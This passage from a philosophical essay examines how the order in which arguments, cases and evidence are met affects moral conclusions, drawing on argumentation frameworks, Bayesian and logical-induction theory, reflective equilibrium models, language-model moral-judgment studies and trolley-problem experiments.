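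Graphs can handle undermining evidence in a way that fixed evidential weights cannot. No single Bayes factor for the debunking argument about the footbridge suited both people who had the intuition and people who didn't. In a graph, an arrow runs from the debunking argument to the argument from that intuition. If someone lacks the argument from intuition, the arrow has no target and nothing else changes. Once one debunking argument has succeeded, a second has no further effect, and answering both would restore the intuition.

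The drawback is that attacks are all or nothing, so the graph can't show the debunking argument merely weakening the intuition. The number of arguments for a conclusion also makes no difference. Ten independent arguments for p are in the same standoff with Q as one would be, because Q and each of the ten attack each other.

Some versions of the theory give each argument a numerical strength instead. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) describes one called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), in which supporting arguments raise an argument's strength and attacking arguments lower it, with strong attackers lowering it more than weak ones. QuAD requires a graph without cycles, so it can't handle two arguments that attack each other. The reflector could get around this by making p a point in the graph, with P supporting it and Q attacking it. Ten supporting arguments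 could then count for more than one, but she would again have to work out whether she had heard five arguments or one argument five times.

### Where order can return

The formal theory takes the arrows as given, but someone has to draw them, and one disputed arrow can change the result. A reflector who has believed q for years because of Q may think that her sense of loyalty is better evidence than any theory about where it came from, and so draw an arrow from Q back to U. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty again and the preferred extensions are {P, U} and {Q}. If she had met U before she had any opinion about families, she might not have drawn the arrow from Q to U, and she would have accepted P.

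The choice of definition can have the same effect. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) lists several alternatives, including naive extensions, which are maximal conflict-free sets and need not defend their members. If U attacks Q but Q does not attack U, the naive extensions are {P, U} and {Q}, so this definition leaves the choice between P and Q open despite the undermining argument. A reflector should therefore choose her definition before she sees which of her views it protects.

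The list of arguments also has to close at some point. Dung imagines an exchange in which you put forward an argument, I attack it, you attack my attack, and I attack your reply. Your first argument stands after each of your turns and falls after each of mine. In the table, a reflector who stopped after two arguments could have ended with no argument, U alone, or both P and U.

The graph contains only the objections someone has thought of. Since people look hardest for flaws in arguments against what they already believe, someone who accepts P early may find U, while someone who started from Q never looks for it. Evaluating each person's graph correctly doesn't make the two people agree.

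Order can also matter again when a reflector chooses among preferred extensions. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) call this choice arbitrary in Dung's system. If she keeps whichever position she reached first, she will accept p or q depending on which argument she heard first. She can avoid this by accepting only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension, but in the standoff between P and Q, no argument does.

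This problem doesn't arise in every graph. Dung proves that a framework with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles. But moral arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other, so each such pair forms a cycle.

### Ranking the values behind the arguments

In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon proposed a principled way to choose. He labeled each argument with the value it promotes, such as life, property or equality, and defined an audience as a ranking of these values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. If no cycle consists entirely of arguments for one value, each complete ranking yields exactly one preferred extension, which is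 never empty.

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident, enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers to save his life. The debate begins with four arguments:

- **A (life).** A person may use someone else's property to save his life.
- **B (property).** It is wrong to infringe property rights. This attacks A.
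- **C (property).** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B.
- **D (life).** Hal could have taken the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he doesn't have to pay. This attacks C.

In Dung's original theory, D is accepted, C is rejected, B is accepted and A is rejected, so Hal should not have taken the insulin. This is odd, since D is meant to help him. Once values are ranked, Hal is justified whichever value comes first. If life ranks above property, D defeats C and B's attack on A fails, leaving A, B and D. If property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B, leaving A, C and D. Only the question of compensation depends on the ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument like A, which is accepted under every ranking, objectively acceptable.

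Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value would be wishful thinking. For example, someone might object that Hal endangered Carla's life. This objection is based on the value of life, as A is, so ranking life first doesn't block it. But it fails if Carla had plenty of insulin.

In the three-argument example, suppose P promotes impartiality and Q promotes loyalty. If the reflector ranks impartiality first, she accepts P and rejects Q, and if she ranks loyalty first, she does the reverse. The order of the arguments has no effect in either case. But whether loyalty matters more than impartiality is very nearly the question she was trying to answer, so by choosing a ranking, she assumes the result of her reflection.

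With U added, she might no longer need the ranking. If U counts as a fact, it defeats Q for every audience, and P becomes objectively acceptable. But as the footbridge case showed, a debunking argument usually depends on a moral premise as well as a factual one, in this case that a feeling of loyalty with such an origin carries no moral weight. Someone who ranks loyalty first can say that this premise belongs to impartiality, in which case U's attack on Q fails for her and the dispute is now about how to label U rather than how to rank the values.

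Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne take up a similar objection from the philosopher John Searle, who holds that people's ordered preferences typically result from practical reasoning and so can't be its starting point. They respond with a dialogue in which the reasoner builds her ranking of values as she goes. She starts with the arguments she wants to keep, the ones she rules out, and others she is willing to use. An opponent raises attacks one at a time. She answers each with a counterargument or by declaring that one value outranks another, and her later answers must respect that declaration. They prove that if any ranking makes the arguments she wants to keep defensible, some dialogue of this kind will find such a ranking. They advise her to make the least committal reply first and note that bad choices can force her to backtrack.

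This lets order back in, as a small example shows. Suppose a woman's inclinations about three dilemmas are as follows:

- When family and strangers compete for her help, she puts loyalty above impartiality.
- When a lie would help strangers, she puts impartiality above honesty.
- When a lie would protect her brother, she puts honesty above loyalty.

No ranking can respect all three inclinations, because they form a circle. If she takes the dilemmas in this order and sticks to her declarations, the first two commit her to loyalty above honesty, and she must lie for her brother. If the dilemma about family and strangers comes last, she has already put impartiality above honesty and honesty above loyalty, so she must put impartiality above loyalty and accept P instead of Q. She could notice the circle and reconsider, but even someone who considers all three dilemmas together has to decide which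 inclination to give up.

### Letting language models draw the graph

Some recent systems use language models to find the arguments and arrows in ordinary text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a pipeline that identifies the parts of an argument, infers how they relate and assembles them into a graph. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) combines language models with argumentation frameworks and uses the grounded extension. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) lets users challenge the model's graph. Such systems are attractive to a moral reflector because the model has not spent years defending q, but the model also reads its arguments in some order.

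Sanayei and colleagues tested whether models can recover the structure of a debate from its text. They took debates from an online collection of arguments for and against proposals, and from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, and removed all information about which arguments attacked or supported which. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, then ranked the arguments by strength, and the researchers compared these rankings with the ones QuAD computes from the full graph. With plain instructions, the average correlation for the online debates was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step analysis. The same change raised the correlation for the play from 0.11 to 0.35, and the models did worse on the two long acts than on the short one.

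Sanayei and colleagues also report that performance fell when they disrupted the flow of the discussion, and that the models had position and length biases, which better prompts reduced. Newer models may do much better, but if a model's reading of the arguments depends on their position, order affects the result before any formal evaluation begins. One could test for this by giving a model the same moral arguments in many shuffled orders and comparing the graphs it draws.

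*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) bears on the problem of objections that nobody happened to raise, though it does not involve computing extensions. The researchers tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model matched each argument to a standard pattern from the work of Douglas Walton and colleagues, such as an argument from analogy or from consequences. Each pattern usually comes with its own critical questions, which the model under test had to answer. Two judge models then scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

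The models' defences scored well above the minimum on every measure, and most of their failures came from giving insufficient grounds. Henselmans and colleagues separately scored the reasoning that led to each verdict and the justification given afterwards, and found that the reasoning held up better under questioning than the justification. Each model they could compare in this way used different patterns of argument in its reasoning and its justification on at least 20% of the dilemmas.

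A person reflecting on moral arguments could use the same lists. The questions she must answer would then depend on the kind of argument she is considering, not on what she had read before it. This would help someone who accepted P early and never thought to test it. But she could still face different questions about the same view if she argued for it by analogy on one day and from its consequences on another. The questions are also general, so they might prompt her to ask whether two cases are alike, but she would still have to work out the difference herself.

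## Reasoners who have not yet drawn every consequence

A person who meets an argument in moral philosophy often learns that her views have a consequence she hadn't noticed, and seldom learns anything new about the world. The claim that p and q cannot both be true (r) may be such a consequence. If r follows from what p and q mean, a perfect reasoner would have known it before anyone argued for it.

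Standard Bayesian theory describes only the perfect reasoner. A logical truth holds in every possible world, and her credences in the worlds add up to 1, so she must be certain of it from the start. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Conditioning on something she is already certain of changes nothing, so she can never learn anything from a proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Logical Induction*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

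The earlier calculations for the three-argument example broke the requirement by assigning a starting credence of 1/4 to the world where p and q are both true, although no such world exists if r is a logical truth. Daniel Garber, who had objected to Field's fixed factors in 1980, soon afterwards offered a way to justify such credences.

### Learning that one claim implies another

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) starts from a puzzle posed by the philosopher Clark Glymour. Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But if Einstein was already certain of this evidence, e, then P(h | e) = P(h) for his theory h, and e could not raise his credence in h. Garber answers that Einstein became more confident because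 he learned that h implies e. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he thought of h.

Someone who makes such a discovery could raise her credence in e given h to 1, then adjust her other credences until they satisfy the laws of probability again. Garber points out that this doesn't determine whether her credence in h should go up or down. It also changes nothing in Einstein's case, because if she is certain of e, her credence in e given h is already 1.

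Garber proposes that the reasoner condition on "h implies e" as she would on an observation. This requires her to have a credence in it strictly between 0 and 1, which seems incoherent. Credences are incoherent if they would lead a person to accept bets that she loses in every possible world, and a bet against a logical truth appears to be such a bet. Garber replies that this depends on which worlds we count as possible. He treats Bayesian theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time. For each problem, the reasoner lists the sentences that interest her, treats each as a unit with no internal structure, and counts every combination of truth values as a possible world. "h implies e" is one of these units, so it is true in some worlds and false in others.

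To make the sentence behave like an implication, Garber adds a constraint:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

One constraint on a reasoner's credences is to give no credence to worlds where A is true, A implies B, and B is false. This constraint provably still allows nearly every statement of implication to have a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a woman has always been certain that breaking a promise to a dying friend is wrong, even in secret. She is considering the principle that an act is wrong unless one could justify it to everyone it affects, but she hasn't worked out whether this principle implies her verdict. Her credences, with numbers from Garber's example, are as follows.

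| | Principle true | Principle false |
|---|---|---|
| It implies her verdict | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It does not | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the principle is 0.4. When she works out that it implies her verdict, only the top row remains, and her credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. But if she had started with 0.1 in the top left cell and 0.3 in each of the others, the same discovery would have lowered it from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber proves only that learning of an implication can raise her credence.

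Since strict conditioning commutes, it makes no difference when she learns the implication. The same is true of r in the three-argument example, provided r is on her list of sentences from the beginning.

Garber's reasoner must still know of every conflict among the sentences on her list that she could find by checking combinations of truth values. Twenty basic sentences have more than a million such combinations.

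Philosophers also disagree about whether Garber solved Glymour's puzzle. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's cannot solve it and that standard Bayesian theory can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* describes proposals from 2015 by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and by Jan Sprenger, in which a theory can explain old evidence without strictly implying it. It argues that these proposals are either unsound or poorly motivated.

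### Beliefs as market prices

Garber describes what a person should do once she has discovered an implication. Garrabrant and colleagues also ask what she should believe while she is still looking for a proof. Their theory, logical induction, treats her credences as prices in a market:

1. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms and adds a finite number of theorems to a list each day.
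2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, see the prices and buy or sell shares. They must be efficient, meaning that the time they take on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader's holdings have a value in each world that the list has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

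A logical inductor is a reasoner whose market no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Before the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents per share. Afterwards every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents on each and its profit grows without limit. The reasoner can prevent this only by raising the price.

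Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any list of this kind, some computer program is a logical inductor. Their program combines more traders each day and sets prices at which the group as a whole can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls the theory a partial solution to that problem.

If a logical inductor's axioms are consistent, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

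Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove. Likewise, if an efficient program can list groups of sentences with exactly one true sentence in each, the prices in each group come to add up to about $1, even before anyone can tell which sentence is true. A reflector of this kind who had often seen principles like p and q conflict could therefore start to doubt that both are true before she found a proof of r.

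### What the theorems leave open

None of this determines what the reasoner must believe on a particular day. If she sets every price to 0 on day 23 and returns to her usual method on day 24, she is still a logical inductor, because only an unlimited profit counts as exploitation and no trader can make one in a day.

She also cannot generally calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can find, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. Anyone with such a program could determine whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible for theories rich enough to describe computer programs.

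The order of the theorems can therefore matter for as long as anyone is reflecting. Two reasoners that use the same program but receive the same theorems in different orders can have different prices on any given day. If the axioms prove or refute a sentence, the difference eventually disappears. For a sentence the axioms leave undecided, Garrabrant and colleagues show only that each final price lies strictly between 0 and 1, not that the two final prices match.

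This gap is serious for moral reflection, because logic alone probably doesn't settle whether strangers' claims count as much as our family's. Two reasoners could meet all the theory's requirements and still disagree about p forever.

A person with limited time also has to decide which consequences to look for first. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program has no way to do this, and cannot be directed to work on one question when someone needs an answer.

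### A budget of three steps

A small example shows how a limited budget can make the order matter even when every step is logically valid. Ada and Ben accept the same seven premises:

1. Suffering is equally bad whoever suffers.
2. If suffering is equally bad whoever suffers, everyone's suffering gives us equal reason to help.
3. If everyone's suffering gives us equal reason to help, strangers' claims on us equal those of our family.
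4. Our family has cared for us more than strangers have.
5. If our family has cared for us more, we owe them more gratitude.
6. If we owe our family more gratitude, we owe them more.
7. Strangers' claims cannot equal those of our family if we owe our family more.

Each has time for three inferences. Ada starts with the argument about suffering, and Ben starts with the argument about gratitude.

| Step | Ada concludes | Ben concludes |
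|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone's suffering gives us equal reason to help | We owe our family more gratitude |
| 2 | p | q |
| 3 | Not q | Not p |

They stop there with opposite views, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. With two more steps, Ada could derive q from premises 4, 5 and 6, which would contradict her third conclusion. Ben could derive p in the same way. Both would then know that at least one of the seven premises is false.

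Ada and Ben can contradict each other only if their premises are inconsistent. Valid reasoning from consistent premises never leads to contradictory conclusions, so stopping early could at most leave Ada with a view on a question where Ben had none. But people's moral premises are often inconsistent, and finding the inconsistency takes work.

With four steps divided equally between the two arguments, Ada could derive both p and q. But she would then accept p, q and premise 7 together without noticing that they conflict. She does better to treat anything she concludes before her budget runs out as provisional, especially if she has followed only one of the arguments.

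Logical induction wouldn't help if the theorem prover treated all seven premises as axioms. Once it had listed them all, no possible world would remain in which to value a trader's shares. No trader could then exploit the market, so any prices would count as a logical inductor's. The market should instead price each premise as a claim, and the prover should list only what logic establishes, which is that the premises are not all true. In the long run, the reasoner's credences that each premise is false must then add up to at least 1. She still has to decide how to divide that doubt among the seven, which is the moral question she started with.

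### Reflective equilibrium

When a person finds that her views conflict, moral philosophers usually recommend reflective equilibrium. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe the method in *Reflective equilibrium*, she starts with her initial views on a topic and tries to systematize them with a theory or a few principles. Where the two disagree, she adjusts one or the other until they fit. Her initial judgments can be about particular cases or general matters (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

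*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a formal model that researchers can run on a computer. The simulated person revises her commitments and her theory in turn, trying to balance staying faithful to her commitments, having a theory that accounts for them, and keeping that theory systematic (DebateLab@KIT, project page *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*). Beisbart, Betz and Brun prove that this process always reaches a fixed point, after which she makes no further revisions.

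A reasoner can reach a fixed point when others are also possible. Simulations with a formal model of this kind show that different starting views need not lead to the same result, though the process increases agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled a community of people who each use the method. Every individual was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community seldom converged on a small number of equilibria, even under many constraints on how people deliberated. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) also use numerical experiments to examine and develop models based on the 2021 model.

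These simulations concern agreement between people, so they don't directly show what happens when one person meets the same cases in different orders, but a simplified version of the method does. Suppose a woman considers five cases in which she can help either a relative or a stranger in greater need. Her first intuition is to help the stranger in cases 1 and 2 and the relative in cases 3, 4 and 5. She has two principles to choose from, "always help the stranger" and "always help the relative". She adopts whichever fits more of her current judgments, then changes any judgments that don't fit.

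If she considers all five cases together, she adopts "always help the relative" by three to two. If she takes them one at a time, starting with case 1, she accepts "always help the stranger" after the first two. In case 3 her intuition is outnumbered two to one, so she changes her judgment. Her intuitions in cases 4 and 5 are then outnumbered three to one and four to one, so she ends up favoring the stranger in every case. If she had started with case 3 and left cases 1 and 2 until last, she would have favored the relative in every case.

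The order matters because she replaces her first intuitions with judgments already changed to fit a principle, and then counts those judgments as support for it. If she kept a record of her first intuitions and counted those instead, she would reach "always help the relative" in any order. Requiring her to stay faithful to her initial commitments tends to make the order matter less in the same way. But any prejudices among her first intuitions would also continue to count.

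Human reflection may never settle. The proof of a fixed point applies to the model, and real people may not follow its rules. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, suggests that a person might reach different equilibria depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or might reach none and keep changing her mind as she reviews arguments she has met before.

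### Limited memory and new ideas

Limited memory can make the order matter even for someone who draws every consequence of what she remembers. Suppose a conclusion follows from two premises together, and neither suggests it alone. She attends three talks, one on each premise and one on something unrelated. If she can remember only the last two talks, she reaches the conclusion in four of the six possible orders. In the other two, the unrelated talk comes between the premises, so she has forgotten the first premise by the time she hears the second. Taking notes would solve this.

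Notes don't help if she can't understand what she is writing down. One lecture might introduce the idea of an agent-relative reason, a reason that applies to a particular person, such as a father's reason to save a child because she is *his* daughter. A second lecture might use this idea to argue that we owe our family more. Someone who attends the second lecture first may be too puzzled by it to recognize an argument for q.

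In this case the order affects her views without violating order independence, because the two orders give her different inputs. She can fix this by going back to the second lecture once she has the idea she needs. Since she often won't know which earlier lectures she misunderstood, she has a reason to revisit old arguments from time to time, even ones she remembers rejecting.

A new idea can also give her another view to choose from. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in impartiality, the view that everyone has equal claims on us, and 1/2 in gratitude, the view that we owe most to those who have cared for us. She then has an intuition about a case that is four times as likely if impartiality is right as if gratitude is, so her credences become 0.8 and 0.2. Then a lecture introduces a third view, that we owe most to those who depend on us. She gives it a credence of 1/3, because it is one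 of three views, and scales down the other two in proportion.

If the lecture comes first, she starts with a credence of 1/3 in each view. Suppose the third view predicts the intuition no better than gratitude does.

| Order | Impartiality | Gratitude | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition, then lecture | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Lecture, then intuition | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The third view does better when it arrives late because she never tests it against the earlier intuition. To correct this, she should ask what credence she would have given the view at the start and then apply all her old evidence to it. That gives the second row in either order. To do this, she needs a record of her evidence, and the views she has formed since may bias her estimate of the starting credence, as they could when she met an unforeseen debunking argument.

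This is another form of Glymour's puzzle about old evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a perfect Bayesian never faces it, because she has every hypothesis in mind from the beginning. Their program finds new "theories" by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns, one after another. They admit that this is little help in coming up with new scientific theories, and it is no more help with moral ones.

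### Order in language models' moral judgments

Some order effects are easy to test in language models, because a researcher can present the same question in two orders without the model retaining any memory of the first attempt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse and presents every pair in both orders. If a model answers "Situation 1" both times, its answers contradict each other, because the label refers to a different situation each time. The study uses both orders because earlier research found that models' answers depend on position.

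*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of order. It gives models everyday dilemmas from Reddit and varies, among other things, whether they state a verdict before or after explaining it. That order affected whom the models blamed, although they received no new moral evidence. Small changes to the wording had little effect, and judgments were least stable in close cases.

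One possible explanation is that a model that explains first can use its explanation to reach the verdict, while a model that gives its verdict first can only defend it. Asking for the explanation first would then allow more reasoning before the verdict, which could change the verdict, much as a larger budget would have changed what Ada and Ben concluded. Neither study tests what happens when a model meets several moral arguments in different orders. Human moral judgments also shift with the order of the cases, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* says it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people to such features of a question.

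## Order effects in people's moral judgments

Most experiments on order effects in moral judgment use trolley problems, such as the case of the man on the footbridge. In the three versions discussed here, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone steps in, and stepping in kills one person.

- **Switch.** She flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
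- **Push.** She pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.
- **Drop.** She pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

People usually judge Push more harshly than Switch. The Doctrine of the Double Effect would justify this, since it holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. The victim's body stops the boxcar in Push and Drop, whereas in Switch the five would survive even if the sidetrack were empty. The doctrine therefore distinguishes Switch from the other two cases, but not Push from Drop.

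### Philosophers and other people

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which case came first. The pairs covered trolley problems, moral luck (a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely), and acting versus failing to act (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering him one's own). Order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

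The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Among those who saw Switch before Push, 62% later endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. People who saw Push first were more likely to rate the two cases as equally bad, which gave them less reason to accept a principle that distinguishes the cases. Philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck also shifted, but their views on a principle about acting and failing to act did not, and the non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern.

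The philosopher Regina Rini asked why people who already knew these cases would not just remember their earlier conclusions. Perhaps the philosophers who shifted had never formed a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this possibility with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The effect size in the table is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

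| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated flipping the switch as slightly good when they judged it first, and slightly bad when they had just judged one of the other cases. Of the people who saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Switch second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

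Because the order was assigned at random, at least a fifth of the participants would presumably have answered differently on whether the two cases were equally bad if they had seen them in the reverse order. Each person saw only one order, so we can't tell which participants these were. Most participants may have been unaffected.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds. In this group, 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the other participants, but the order affected their ratings just as much.

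About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on trolley problems and the doctrine before the study, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Neither group showed smaller order effects than the other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally if Switch came first and 56% if it came second. For all the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The study compared many subgroups, and the difference between specialists and the rest was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that specialists do better and not enough evidence that they do worse. The self-reports are weaker evidence than the comparison by specialty, since professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable.

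The order effect on support for the doctrine did not recur. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the original and could easily be chance. However, only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the 2012 study and had not heard of research on how philosophers answer trolley problems. That is too few to rule out a shift as large as the original one, so the 2012 result remains unconfirmed.

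The choice of cases had a clearer effect on people's principles. Of the non-philosophers who saw Push, 60% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who saw Drop, although the doctrine treats Push and Drop alike. The difference among philosophers was in the same direction, but it was smaller and not statistically significant. A commutative rule would not prevent this effect, because the two groups saw different cases.

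### Is there any expert advantage?

Some philosophers respond to experiments on ordinary people by arguing that training makes philosophers' judgments about cases more reliable, as it does mathematicians' judgments about proofs. The 2015 results count against this reply. Horvath and Wiegmann looked for this advantage across a wider set of biases in a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested five framing effects, in which the description of a case changes but the order does not. In one case, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five who will live or the one who will die.

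Across the five cases, the framing influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the shark case, the wording had a significant effect only on laypeople, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a real advantage for the philosophers. This is weak evidence for an advantage, because a significant result in one group but not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. In a later discussion, Wiegmann added that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for testing five effects at once, though he would still bet on it.

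Even if expertise protects some of philosophers' judgments from bias, they can't tell which ones just by thinking about it. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest that a defender of expertise would have to show this experimentally, one kind of bias at a time.

### Why Switch moves more than Push

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier experiments people were less accepting of an action they normally approve of when they judged it after one they condemn, but their judgment of the condemned action hardly changed with the order. In a 2008 study of the trolley problem that they review, 94% of people accepted flipping the switch when that case came first, and 78% when it came after the footbridge case. Pushing the man off the footbridge was accepted by 46% and 48% in the two orders.

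In one experiment, 50 people judged five trolley cases that changed a little at a time from Push to Switch. Half started with Push and half with Switch. They rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, while Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 25 people who saw Switch first, 17 agreed with flipping the switch, whereas 17 of the 25 who saw it last disagreed.

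The effect was larger than in earlier studies, and Wiegmann and colleagues suspect the small steps were responsible. Someone who goes straight from Push to Switch can see that the cases differ, but someone who takes four small steps may never notice a difference big enough to justify changing her answer. Of the 20 people who began by disapproving of Push, only three had changed to approval by the time they reached Switch. The experiment did not compare small steps with large ones, so their explanation is still a conjecture.

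Wiegmann and colleagues offer one of several proposed explanations for the asymmetry. They suggest that people feel more need to justify forbidding something than permitting it. A person who condemns pushing the man may settle on a principle such as "never kill an innocent person", which also rules out flipping the switch. A person who starts by approving of flipping the switch needs no principle, so she has none to apply to Push.

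Another proposal is that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an aversion that carries over to the next case, whereas Switch provokes too little feeling to influence later judgments.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann instead proposed an explanation based on causal structure. In Push, the act leads to the death, which leads to the rescue, while in Switch the act leads to the death and the rescue along separate paths. Someone who starts with Push attends to the path from the act to the death, which she can also find in Switch. Someone who starts with Switch attends to the path from the act to the rescue, but in Push the only path to the rescue runs through the death.

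Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tried to decide between the last two explanations by removing most of the emotion. They first repeated the usual experiment with 162 people and found the usual asymmetry. They then replaced the people in the stories with teacups. In one story, a toy train will smash five cups unless someone diverts it towards one cup. In another, a toy truck will smash several unless someone throws a cup at it.

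The order still mattered when participants judged whether the agent should break one cup to save five, so an order effect does not require strong emotion. This time, the effect worked in both directions. Diverting the train became less acceptable after the case with the throw, and throwing a cup became more acceptable after the case with the train. The causal explanation predicts only the first change. The order had no significant effect when participants instead judged whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking teacups. Mihailov and colleagues favor the causal explanation overall but admit that they cannot explain the two-way effect.

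The asymmetry between Switch and Push may also be a matter of degree. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger sample, people judged Push slightly less harshly after Switch, with an effect size of 0.18. A study of 162 people would usually miss an effect that small. Perhaps firm judgments influence less firm ones more than the reverse, and most people condemn Push more firmly than they approve of Switch. This would fit the teacup case, since few people have firm views about throwing a teacup.

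### Learning from the first case

Someone who judges Switch more harshly after seeing Push may have learned something. Thinking about Push might make her notice that killing one person to save five is harder to justify than she had assumed. Horne and Livengood therefore use "updating effect" for a difference in people's answers partway through a series, and reserve "ordering effect" for a difference in their answers after they have seen all the cases.

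Even a commutative reasoner would show an updating effect. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that flipping the switch is wrong. When she considers Switch, flipping the switch seems fine, and this intuition has a Bayes factor of 1/2 for the claim that flipping it is wrong. When she considers Push, pushing seems terrible, and this intuition has a Bayes factor of 4 for the same claim.

| Order | After the first case | After the second case | Credence when asked about Switch |
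|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, then Push | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Push, then Switch | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

She ends at 0.67 in both orders. But the usual experiment asks about each case as soon as it appears, so it records 0.33 in the first order and 0.67 in the second. In the first order she has changed her mind about Switch by the end, but nobody asks her again. A researcher would therefore report a large effect of order, though her final conclusions don't depend on it. Wiegmann and colleagues even designed their software to stop people from changing earlier answers.

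To separate the two kinds of effect, researchers could show everyone both cases before asking for any verdict, with half reading Push first and half reading Switch first. They would have to vary the order of the questions independently of the order of the cases, since answering one question may influence the answer to the next. If people who answered the questions in the same order still gave different verdicts depending on which case they read first, that would be an ordering effect, which the commutative reasoner in the table would not show.

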